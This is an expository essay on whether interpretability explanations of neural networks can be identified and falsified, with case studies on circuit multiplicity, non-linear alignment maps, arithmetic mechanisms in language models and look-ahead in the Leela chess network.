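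The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with procedures. No network had only one circuit with only one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may not have this problem, but think anyone who believes this should show why it would disappear.

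### Matching any algorithm to any network

Méloux and colleagues searched among groups of neurons. Other researchers search more widely with a map that describes a layer's activations in new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to each variable in the claimed procedure, swap their values between two inputs, and translate the result back into activations. The map has to be reversible. Researchers usually also require it to be linear, like a rotation, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

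Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about the input.
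3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one pattern of activations that would lead to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every possible output.

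Roughly, the result holds because the map can work as an enormous lookup table. Every input produces its own pattern of activations, so the map can assign to each pattern the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input. A swap then mixes coordinates from two inputs. The map can send each mixture to a pattern that makes the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption guarantees that such a pattern exists. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

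By Popper's standard, the claim "some map matches this algorithm to the network" has almost no empirical content, like "there are white ravens". If the theorem's assumptions hold, such a map is guaranteed to exist, so once the network's ordinary answers are known to be right, no further result could refute the claim. A test could refute the narrower claim that some rotation of layer 8 predicts at least 90 per cent of the answers after swaps, just as a search could refute "there is a white raven in this cage".

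A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the indirect-object task, in which a model completes a sentence with the right person's name. Their non-linear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model, the most flexible map scored nearly 100 per cent throughout the model's training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own.

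The choice of map also affected where in the network a procedure seemed to be. In a small network that compared two pairs of inputs, linear maps found the intermediate values easily in the first layers but not in the third, while non-linear maps found them in every layer. A third algorithm for the same task stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were not flexible enough for it, so the experiments don't show that researchers can match every algorithm in practice.

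In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the non-linear maps did well on new sentences containing familiar names but failed on names that weren't in the map's training data. A researcher who claims to have found a procedure should therefore test the map on new names as well as new sentences. Requiring the map to be linear also helps, but it isn't a complete safeguard, because linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself and may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly, but they admit they can't formally justify their inclination to trust the linear results.

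The theorem covers only algorithms that give the same ordinary answers as the network, which limits the threat it poses to many shortcut claims. The overlap and entailment procedures give different answers for "The actor paid the doctor", so the company can test them without a map. If the classifier answered every such pair correctly, the company would need evidence from inside the network to test a claim about how it did so. But a flexible map can score 100 per cent on swaps even in a network that fails the task, so researchers should always report the network's ordinary answers as well.

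### A formula for comparing explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers state three choices before they look for an explanation:

- μ, the questions they will ask about the network and how much weight each gets
- ℰ, the class of explanations they will consider
- D, the measure of how wrong an explanation's answer is

The risk of an explanation e is its average error over the questions:

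L(e) = average over questions q drawn from μ of D(q(C), S(e, q)),

where C is the network together with the inputs of interest, q(C) is the true answer to question q, and S(e, q) is the answer that the explanation predicts. The best explanation has the lowest risk, and it is identifiable if no other candidate in ℰ does equally well, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore.

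Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case in which each question is what the network will answer after a swap, and a wrong prediction counts as an error of 1. In the earlier example, the overlap procedure correctly predicted the network's answer for five of the six invented swaps, so its risk was 1/6. The entailment procedure's risk was 1/3.

If even the lowest risk is high, none of the candidates is a good explanation. If several share the lowest risk, the paper advises reporting all of them instead of picking one. It concedes that researchers could still choose the questions and candidates to favour the explanation they prefer, but they would have to disclose those choices.

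### Too little evidence, or two causes at once

Several decision procedures may fit the evidence equally well because the evidence is too limited to separate them, as with the neuron that could stand for either "doctor" or "male", or because the network contains several mechanisms that can each produce the answer alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of the second case, in which two components, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is 1.

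To apply this to a shortcut, imagine a network that reads chest X-rays. Component A detects a metal token, component B detects signs of pneumonia in the lungs, and the network reports pneumonia if either is active. Suppose half the patients have pneumonia, and the token appears in all of their images and no others. The table shows the risk of four explanations. Under each one, the network uses only the components listed. The last column gives equal weight to three questions: what the network reports on ordinary images, with A forced on, and with B forced on.

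| Components in the explanation | Risk on ordinary images | Risk on all three questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| A (token) | 0 | 0.17 |
| B (lungs) | 0 | 0.17 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Three explanations predict the network's output perfectly on ordinary images: one contains only component A, one contains only component B, and one contains both. When an experimenter forces A on, the network classifies every patient as having pneumonia. The B-only explanation predicts no change, so it is wrong about the healthy half of the patients. Forcing B on rules out the A-only explanation in the same way, leaving the explanation that contains both.

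Someone who edits only the images could draw the wrong conclusion about the same network. Painting out the token in a sick patient's X-ray wouldn't change the answer, because B would still be active, so the tester might conclude that the network doesn't use the token. But adding the token to a healthy patient's X-ray would change the answer to "pneumonia". Anyone testing for a shortcut should therefore add the cue as well as remove it. This network uses both the token and the lungs, so a critic who claims it uses only one of them would be wrong.

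When several causes are at work, the remedy is to ask more questions, especially about interventions on single components. More questions can rule out explanations that had fit perfectly, but they can't make an imperfect explanation perfect. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the causes.

When there is too little evidence, the paper recommends narrowing the class of explanations, for example by limiting how flexible a probe or a map may be. This works well against lookup tables. But it would be a poor way to decide what the translation neuron represents, because excluding "male" would leave "doctor" as the answer without any evidence for it. Testing the neuron on a few sentences about male teachers and female doctors would be much better.

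### If there is one true algorithm

A realist about algorithms would say that the network carries out a particular procedure whether or not anyone can identify it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a view of this kind in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer. They also require explanations to be falsifiable.

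The two XOR procedures match the network's behaviour equally well, and a realist would expect at most one of them to match its steps. But Méloux and colleagues' tests also examined intermediate steps, and both procedures passed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that realists still need identifiability, because finding the true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set out three conditions, adapted from earlier work, for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to alter the activations so that the model treats an input without the property as if it had it. On the training data, the translation neuron could meet all three conditions for "doctor" and also for "male".

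Realists accept that the best explanation depends partly on the asker's concepts and purposes, including how much precision they need. A realist can therefore treat some rival explanations as descriptions of one computation at different levels of detail, like the readings of the neuron that registers how many inputs are 1. "Doctor" and "male" can't be reconciled this way, because they predict different outputs for female doctors. Realism implies that there is a right answer about whether a system relies on a shortcut, which gives researchers a reason to keep looking, but it doesn't provide a test for finding that answer.

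### Choosing the simpler or more useful explanation

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Simplicity is one of the explanatory virtues, the qualities that make one explanation better than another. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a companion paper, gives a unified account of these virtues and uses it to compare methods for studying networks.

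Such preferences can reduce the number of candidates, and they are a sensible defence against maps that perform the whole computation themselves, but they don't always leave a single candidate. In the example with two components, the explanation with only A and the one with only B are equally simple, and no rule that treats the components alike can choose between them. A preference for simplicity would also exclude the right explanation, which contains both. Méloux and colleagues similarly report that choosing the smallest circuits did not leave a single explanation in their experiments.

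Choosing the simplest procedure that fits the evidence is especially risky when testing for shortcuts. Checking for shared words is simpler than working out who paid whom, so always preferring the simpler procedure tends to lead to the conclusion that the classifier uses the shortcut. Like the maxim from animal psychology, this preference is a default and not evidence about the classifier.

Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control the network, so to them it may not matter that several explanations fit. Méloux and colleagues compare such explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic position, and adds that once researchers have fixed the questions, the candidate explanations and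 the measure of error, finding the best one is an objective problem.

Pragmatism works well for an engineer who wants to repair a model. If removing a set of features stops a classifier from using people's gender to predict their professions, including on new data, the repair is useful even if nobody can say exactly what each feature represents. Pragmatism helps less if the engineer checks usefulness only on the usual data, where a shortcut also works. The two readings of the translation neuron make the same predictions about male doctors, but someone who needs to translate a text about a female doctor has a practical reason to find out which is right.

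### Different circuits with the same function

Another reply is that explanations that look different may describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. A model reads six words, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and has to produce the sixth. Four versions of the task used words of different frequency, from fairly rare to very common, and a fifth, mixed version served as a control. For each of the five versions, they ran an automatic search for circuits three times on each of five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

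The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, two circuits for words of the same frequency shared on average only 38.5 per cent of the connections that appeared in either. Two circuits for words of different frequencies shared 36.6 per cent, so most of the variation came from repeating the search, and word frequency added little.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the remaining differences mattered by starting with the connections found for every version of the task and adding those found for only one. Depending on the model, the added connections helped the other versions 81 to 97 per cent as much as they helped the version they were found for. This suggests that they did not perform a special computation for rare words, which should have helped mainly with rare words. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most versions alone recovered at least 99 per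 cent of the circuits' performance.

One result does look like specialisation. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were right 92.1 per cent of the time on common words, but circuits found with common words were right only 71.7 per cent of the time on rarer ones. The group attributes this to the circuits for rarer words being larger. In a second task, about subjects and verbs, those circuits were not consistently larger, and the difference was reversed in four of the five models.

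Failing to find separate mechanisms would mean little if the method could not detect them, so the group trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. One cue required the model to copy from the text, and the other required it to ignore the text and answer from memory. In six models, ablation had already shown that the two rules relied on different components, and the circuit search also detected this difference. For the copying task, the transfer test could reliably detect an advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The group did not look for specialisation at particular word positions or in features within a component.

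These results affect claims that a model switches to a shortcut when a cue is present. Finding one circuit on inputs with the cue and another on inputs without it is weak evidence of a switch, because two searches on the same kind of input may also return different circuits. A better test is to evaluate each circuit on the other kind of input, where a large drop in performance would support the claim. If both circuits transfer well, the model may be using one mechanism throughout, which could be either the shortcut or the intended solution. Bayat Makou and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a task in which the model only has to copy a word.

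## Do language models add by an algorithm or by many small rules?

Addition is a harder case than copying a word, because several procedures give the right answer. Children learn to line up the digits, add each column and carry. Somebody could also memorise a large table of sums, or combine rough rules such as "the answer is between 150 and 180" and "the answer ends in 8". Only column addition works for numbers of any length, but any of the three can produce a high score on short sums.

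Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, claim that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than by following a general algorithm or memorising the answers. In their account, each rule belongs to a single MLP neuron. They mainly studied Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, and repeated the main experiments on the larger Llama3-70B and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt contained two whole numbers from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operations, as in "226 - 68 =". The model had to give the answer as a single token, without writing out any steps.

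The group patched in activations from prompts such as "21 + 17 =" and found a circuit of the MLP layers and a few attention heads. Multiplication needed 20 heads and the other operations 6 each. Three heads serve all four operations. One copies the first number to the final position, another copies the operation sign, and the third copies the second number. The later MLP layers then produce the answer at that position.

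The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations. Faithfulness here is the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, where logits are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. A circuit can therefore get close to 1 on a problem even when a wrong answer has a slightly higher logit than the right one, so an average of 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit got 96 per cent as many answers right as the full model.

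The group then looked at individual neurons in the later layers. Keeping about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, was enough for high faithfulness. On average, pairs of operations shared only 54 per cent of the neurons that mattered to either, so the group analysed each operation separately.

### Following 226 − 68

In the first layer of Llama3-8B, some neurons respond to properties of a single number, such as being above 100 (226, for example) or ending in 8 (68, for example). After the attention heads have copied the two numbers to the final position, a neuron in layer 24 activates because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to only one of the numbers, for example when the first is even. These often pass information to later layers instead of raising the logits of particular answers.

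The table shows how three rules could together identify 158, though none has to do so alone. The first is the neuron in layer 24, and the other two are invented examples of the kinds of rule the group describes.

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Between 130 and 160 | Ends in 8 | Rules that raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| 157 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
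| 168 | yes | no | yes | 2 |

In the real model many more neurons contribute, and by different amounts.

To count such neurons, the group first listed the types of rule they saw in activation patterns. A rule could require that a number fall in a range, leave a certain remainder or match a digit pattern, or that the two numbers be equal. For division, the list also included neurons that promote a small set of unrelated answers. A program then compared each neuron with each rule. If k prompts fit the rule, the program took the k prompts to which the neuron responded or contributed most. It accepted the match if the two sets of prompts overlapped by at least 0.6. For each operation, 91 per cent of the 3,200 top neurons matched at least one rule.

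An overlap of 0.6 is harder to reach by chance for some rules than for others. With numbers from 0 to 300, about 9 per cent of subtractions have a result between 150 and 180, so an unrelated neuron would overlap with that rule by about 0.09. But the first number is even in half of all subtractions, so an unrelated neuron would overlap with that rule by about 0.5. The program also had many rules to try, including 83 of the remainder type alone for each number it can apply to. Running the same program on a network with random weights would show how much of the 91 per cent comes from the method.

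### Removing the rules

If the rules produce the answers, removing the neurons for one rule should mainly reduce accuracy on the problems to which that rule applies. For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues set its neurons to zero and tested the model on 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that didn't, all of which it had previously answered correctly. On the problems that fit, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent. It fell less on the others, so general damage to the network can't explain the whole effect.

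A fall of 29 points still leaves the model right about two-thirds of the time. The group says this is because some neurons fail to respond to problems that fit their rule, and because several other rules support each answer.

The second experiment therefore removed neurons from several rules at once. For each problem, the group listed the rules that fit the numbers and the correct answer, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. As a control, they removed the same number of neurons chosen at random from rules that did not fit. Removing the matching neurons lowered accuracy much more in all four models. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 per layer cut accuracy almost to zero, even at the earliest point in training when the model could do arithmetic well.

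The claim could have failed these tests. Reproducing the answers might have required most of the neurons, or few neurons might have matched any rule. Removing a rule's neurons might have lowered accuracy equally on all problems, or by no more than removing randomly chosen neurons did. The results therefore support the claim that many neurons respond to simple numerical patterns and that the model needs them for problems with those patterns.

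These experiments are weaker evidence that the model doesn't use an algorithm. Suppose a model adds column by column and has neurons that write out the result. Some of those neurons would respond when the answer ends in 8, and the matching program would label them with that rule. Removing them would mainly cause errors on problems whose answers end in 8. The second experiment has the same weakness, because it uses the right answer to choose which neurons to remove.

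### Addition with waves

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation as a combination of waves over the possible answers. A wave that repeats every 2 numbers can favour all the even ones, and one that repeats every 10 can favour all those ending in 8. A wave that repeats only every 520 numbers can favour answers of roughly the right size but can't pick out a single one. For 15 + 93, short waves favour 98, 108 and 118 over their neighbours, and long waves favour 108 over the other two.

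The group tested this mainly on GPT-2-XL, after training it further on addition problems with numbers up to 260. They removed either the long or the short waves from the outputs of its MLP layers, its attention layers or both. The table gives the percentage of right answers, which was 99.7 with nothing removed.

| Waves removed | From MLP layers | From attention layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
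| Long | 35.9 | 99.1 | 5.9 |
| Short | 98.1 | 78.4 | 27.1 |

The model's errors also fit the account. Without the long waves in its MLP layers, the model was typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without the short waves in its attention layers, it was wrong by less than 6. This is a strong test of the account, because a model that didn't separate size from remainders would be unlikely to make such different errors.

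Zhou and colleagues also looked at the errors of models whose activations they could not inspect. All the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 87 per cent of those of Google's PaLM-2, were multiples of 10. That is consistent with the models using waves to add, but a child who forgets to carry from the units column is also wrong by exactly 10.

How a model adds can depend on its training. When the group trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights, the model reached 94.4 per cent accuracy without any of the short waves, and its errors were often off by 1.

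### Addition on a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They describe how each model represents a number a by nine values: a itself, and

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each T gives a position on a dial with T steps. As a increases, its position moves round the dials and along a line, so the shape is called a helix. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. On the dial with 10 steps, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. These add up to 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees. That is the position of 4, the last digit of 14.

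To test whether the model uses this shape, they replaced the activation for one number with a helix approximation of the activation from another problem. Patching in the full activation raised the logit of the other problem's answer by up to 8.34, and the helix approximation raised it by up to 7.21. An equally flexible approximation, using nine powers of the number, raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the method doesn't find a useful helix in just any arrangement of the numbers.

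In GPT-J, they found that attention heads copy the two helices to the final position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1 per cent of the neurons were enough to solve 80 per cent of the problems. When they replaced the inputs to these neurons with values calculated from the helix account, the model kept about 75 per cent of that performance.

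The researchers could not isolate the step in which the model adds the angles. They suggest that it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but this is a guess. The evidence is weaker for Llama3.1-8B than for the other two models. They also acknowledge that the clock may be only one of several methods a model uses.

### Rivals or different levels of description

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) mentions another account, by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in which one path in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out its last digit. For 47 + 38, the first might give "about 83" and the second "ends in 5", which together give 85. The rough estimate has to be within 5 of the right answer, or the model will choose 75 or 95 instead.

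*Modular Arithmetic* reports that a wide range of models have separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and treats these as more than heuristics. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which studies sums of several numbers, describes each digit of the answer using the quantities in column addition. Each digit is the remainder when r + c is divided by 10, where r is the sum of the digits in that column and c is the carry from the column to its right.

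The table gives a result that would count against each account.

| Account | How the model adds | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many rules | Neurons for different patterns each raise some answers | Removing one rule's neurons harms all problems equally |
| Waves | Long waves give the size, short waves the remainders | Removing the short waves causes errors of 10 or 100 |
| Clock | It adds the positions of the two numbers on several dials | Helix approximations work no better than other equally flexible ones |
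| Two paths | It finds the rough size and the last digit separately | Changing the rough size also changes the last digit |
| Columns | It adds each pair of digits and carries | Changing the carry has no effect on the next digit |

The first four accounts could all be true of one model. For example, a neuron that responds when the sum ends in 8 implements a rule in the first account. Its response also fits a wave with a period of 10, corresponds to one position on a dial with 10 steps, and belongs to the path for the last digit. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features matter but consider them only part of the mechanism. Their account largely describes what single neurons respond to, while the clock account describes how the model represents and combines numbers.

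The accounts still conflict on some points. One neuron that matters for subtraction in Llama3-8B responds when the result is a multiple of 8, and the ten answers it boosts most, such as 192, 384 and 96, are all multiples of 8. The clock account does not predict this neuron, because no dial in the helix has 8 steps. This suggests that a full description needs more than the four dials, but it doesn't refute the clock account, since the neuron comes from a slightly different model and the clock may not be the only method.

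The two studies also differ on which components perform the addition. In the GPT-2-XL experiments, the attention layers were mainly responsible for the remainders. In Llama3-8B, the three shared heads only copy the numbers and the operation sign, and the MLP layers do the rest. This may be a real difference between the models, especially as one had extra training on addition.

Column addition is the most distinct rival because it needs an intermediate result, the carry, that the other accounts don't. In 47 + 38, the units add up to 15, so a model that adds in columns would write 5 and carry 1. In 11 + 22, the carry is zero. If an experimenter replaced the carry in the first problem with the zero from the second, this model should answer 75. If the experimenter instead swapped in the rough size of the second problem's answer, a model with two paths should answer 35, the number nearest to 33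 that ends in 5. Finding a place in the network where swaps reliably produced answers like 75 would be evidence of carrying. The experimenter would have to search with simple maps and check the result on new pairs, because with a flexible enough map one can find almost any procedure.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

A rule could also depend on the format of the problem. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations written as symbols, word problems and Python code. They found the most important neurons in the later layers for each format, then looked for neurons common to all three.

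The formats shared a small core of neurons. When the group kept only these neurons in the later MLP layers and ablated the rest, the models recovered most of their performance on addition and subtraction. When the group ablated the shared neurons instead, performance fell quickly. Keeping or ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues next chose calculations that Llama-3-8B got right in one format but wrong when written in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the final position from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. For division, it corrected about 90 per cent when the activations came from word problems, but the results with code varied more. Copying the activations of random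 neurons corrected almost none of the failures. They conclude that the failures mostly come from different activations in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits for each format.

The 97 per cent result is less surprising than it seems. These neurons are in the layers that produce the answer, so their activations in a successful run may already carry the answer 158. Inserting them could then make the model output 158 whatever the earlier error, such as an attention head copying the wrong number. A comparison with random neurons can't rule this out. The group also describes a control that uses activations from a problem with different numbers, which would be more informative. If those activations made the model give the other problem's answer, the neurons would be carrying an answer rather than repairing a calculation.

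The study is evidence against one version of the heuristic account, in which the model has separate rules for each way of writing a problem. The result is compatible with the general version, which doesn't require the rules to be specific to a format. But it isn't strong evidence for that version, because a model that used a clock or added in columns could also send every format through the same final neurons.

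The rule labels give the account some further support. If a neuron follows a rule, it should receive the same label in all three formats. On average over the four operations, 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B received exactly the same set of labels, far more than when the group shuffled the labels. But the matching is loose enough that shuffled labels often match too. For multiplication, an average of 76 per cent of a neuron's labels matched between any two formats, compared with 57 per cent after shuffling. For addition, 190 of the 784 shared neurons received no label.

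### How much the claim forbids

The claim that a model adds with "some collection of simple rules" rules out very little. Every procedure for adding numbers up to 300 is equivalent to some collection of rules, since you could write a separate rule for each pair of numbers. The claim rules out more if the list of rule types and the threshold are fixed, because the share of matching neurons could then have been 20 per cent instead of 91. But the group found the types by looking at the neurons, and they suggest that the unlabelled neurons may follow rules that people haven't recognised yet. If researchers can add a type whenever a neuron doesn't fit, no neuron can count against the claim.

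Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the list reflects patterns people can recognise, and that their models process a number such as 226 as one token, so a model that processes each digit separately might work differently. Researchers could test the list by applying it, unchanged, to a model that was not used to create it and comparing the share it matches with the share expected from random networks.

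The main experiments also used only problems that the models answered correctly. This makes it easier to find the parts that produce right answers, but it can leave out most of a model's behaviour. Llama3-8B got 97 per cent of the additions and 96 per cent of the subtractions right. Pythia-6.9B got only 30 per cent of the additions and 4 per cent of the subtractions right, so its subtraction circuit describes 1 problem in 25. GPT-J got 23 per cent of these additions right, but it got 80.5 per cent right in the clock study, which used smaller numbers and added instructions to the prompt.

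The rival procedures are also most likely to differ in their errors. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) mentions earlier findings that models good at ordinary addition did badly with unfamiliar symbols and sometimes gave different answers to A + B and B + A. The models may have failed with symbols only because they didn't recognise the numbers. Different answers to A + B and B + A are harder to reconcile with a reliable general procedure, though random mistakes could also cause them.

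The heuristics study compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got wrong with 50 that it got right. The researchers first suggested that the model fails when too few rules apply, but more rule neurons applied to the problems it got wrong. They then added up how much the rule neurons raised the right answer, and found a slightly higher total for the problems the model got right. So the number of applicable rules does not explain the errors, and the strength of the rules explains them only weakly.

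### A test with larger numbers

The original study limited the numbers to 300 for efficiency, but Llama3-8B reads every number up to 999 as a single token. A severe test could therefore have the model add two numbers from 301 to 499. The sums would lie between 602 and 998, above the study's largest sum of 600, and the model could still give each answer as one token.

One neuron in the last layer responds to sums with a 6 in the tens place, especially those that end in 64. The answers it promotes most include 164 and 464, but also 663 and 963, which no addition in the study could produce. If the neuron follows a general digit pattern, it should be active for 466 + 498 = 964, and removing it should make that answer less likely. If it learned a rule only for smaller sums, it should stay inactive.

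To test the whole account, researchers could keep the neurons and rules found on numbers up to 300 and use them to predict Llama3-8B's answers to 2,000 of the larger additions. They would need to score the model's errors separately, because if the model is still right 97 per cent of the time, someone who always predicts the correct sum will also be right 97 per cent of the time. For the other 60 or so additions, the rules would have to predict the model's actual wrong answers. Researchers could compare these predictions with those of column addition, in which a missed carry makes the answer too small by 10 or 100. They should set a pass mark in advance, such as predicting half of the errors.

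The same test would show whether the rules are a shortcut. If accuracy stays high on the larger sums, the rules are at least general enough for three-digit addition. If accuracy collapses while the model can still read and write the numbers involved, the rules are a shortcut.

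## Do game-playing networks look ahead or match patterns?

The alternative to a collection of simple rules is clearer in chess than in addition. A player can look ahead by working out the opponent's reply to a move and the best answer to that reply. Programmers have long written chess programs that do this, so researchers know what kind of procedure to look for in a network.

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. The network suggests moves, and the search program explores the positions they lead to. The network can also play alone, in which case it receives one position and outputs a probability for each legal move without trying any of them out. A bot that plays this way has a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess, far above the ratings of most amateurs.

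One claim is that the network judges the current position by learned patterns. For example, a knight that attacks two pieces at once is often well placed, and a network could recognise that arrangement without representing what happens next. The rival claim is that the network represents moves it would make later and uses them to choose its current move.

The claim that a network looks ahead would be false if altering its information about later moves never affected its present choice. The claim that it matches patterns rules out such an effect only if it means that the network doesn't represent later moves. Otherwise no result could disprove it, because any choice would count as a response to some pattern, such as "a knight sacrifice that a pawn must accept, after which the rook gives checkmate". The claim that a model adds with some collection of simple rules has the same problem.

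### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for positions that simple pattern matching probably can't solve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. White gives up the knight to set up the rook's move, which is the third move if each player's turn counts as one.

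They discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller network gave any of the player's moves a probability above 10 per cent. They kept the others only if Leela gave each of those moves at least 50 per cent and the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, which made the continuation predictable. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent, remained.

This filter makes look-ahead more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Leela has 109 million parameters and the small network has 390,000, so Leela may simply have learned more patterns.

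### Three lines of evidence

Leela is a transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model has separate activations for each token. Jenner and colleagues guessed that information about a later move would be in the activations for the square where the piece lands.

They first tested this by patching. They altered each puzzle's board slightly, for instance by removing a pawn, so that Leela no longer favoured the winning move but the small network's output hardly changed. They then copied activations from the altered board into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares, which exclude the altered square and the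 first move's landing square, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55.

The group also found an attention head, L12H12, that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. Leela's heads have about 1.5 million attention weights, which set how much information passes between each pair of squares. Setting only the weight for this connection to zero lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

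Other heads connect squares according to how one type of piece moves, so a "rook head" links squares that a rook could move between. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the group stopped the heads for the piece that makes that move from carrying information away from the square where it lands. This lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of those puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

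Finally, the group trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from Leela's activations and the first move's landing square. The probe was right 92 per cent of the time on new puzzles, compared with 15 per cent for probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights.

Each result has another possible explanation when taken alone. The probe may have found information that the network doesn't use. The patching result could mean that h4 matters because it is near the king, which a pattern-matching network could take into account without representing the rook's move. Ablating a connection shows that it matters but not what information it carries. Someone who accepts all three results but rejects look-ahead has to explain why the activations identify the third move, why the square where it lands is so influential, and why the connection from that square to the first move's landing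 square matters so much.

If a network that only matched patterns had a 1 in 5 chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, it would pass all three only 0.8 per cent of the time. But the tests are not independent, because they use the same network and largely the same puzzles, and the group modelled the probe on L12H12. A flaw in how the group chose the puzzles could therefore affect every result.

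The choice of puzzles affected the results. In 83 per cent of the filtered puzzles, compared with only 47 per cent before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In the remaining filtered puzzles, the effects were generally much weaker, and the single connection in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other connections combined.

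Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle. They did not test whether Leela compares several lines, and they don't claim that it looks ahead in every position.

### Longer sequences and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied these methods to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's landing square had a small effect, and a probe could predict that move only slightly better from Leela than from a random network. Cruz concludes that Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead, but that this is near its limit.

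Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other, as one would expect if Leela compared the two lines. But the selection requirements excluded nearly all of the 4 million puzzles Cruz started with, and the results for each type of position come from 36 to 111 puzzles.

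The heads that mattered depended on where the first three moves landed:

| Landing squares of the first three moves | Heads with a strong effect |
|---|---|
| The reply lands on the first move's square, the third move elsewhere | L12H12 |
| All three land on the same square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| The reply lands elsewhere, and the third move lands on the reply's square | None |
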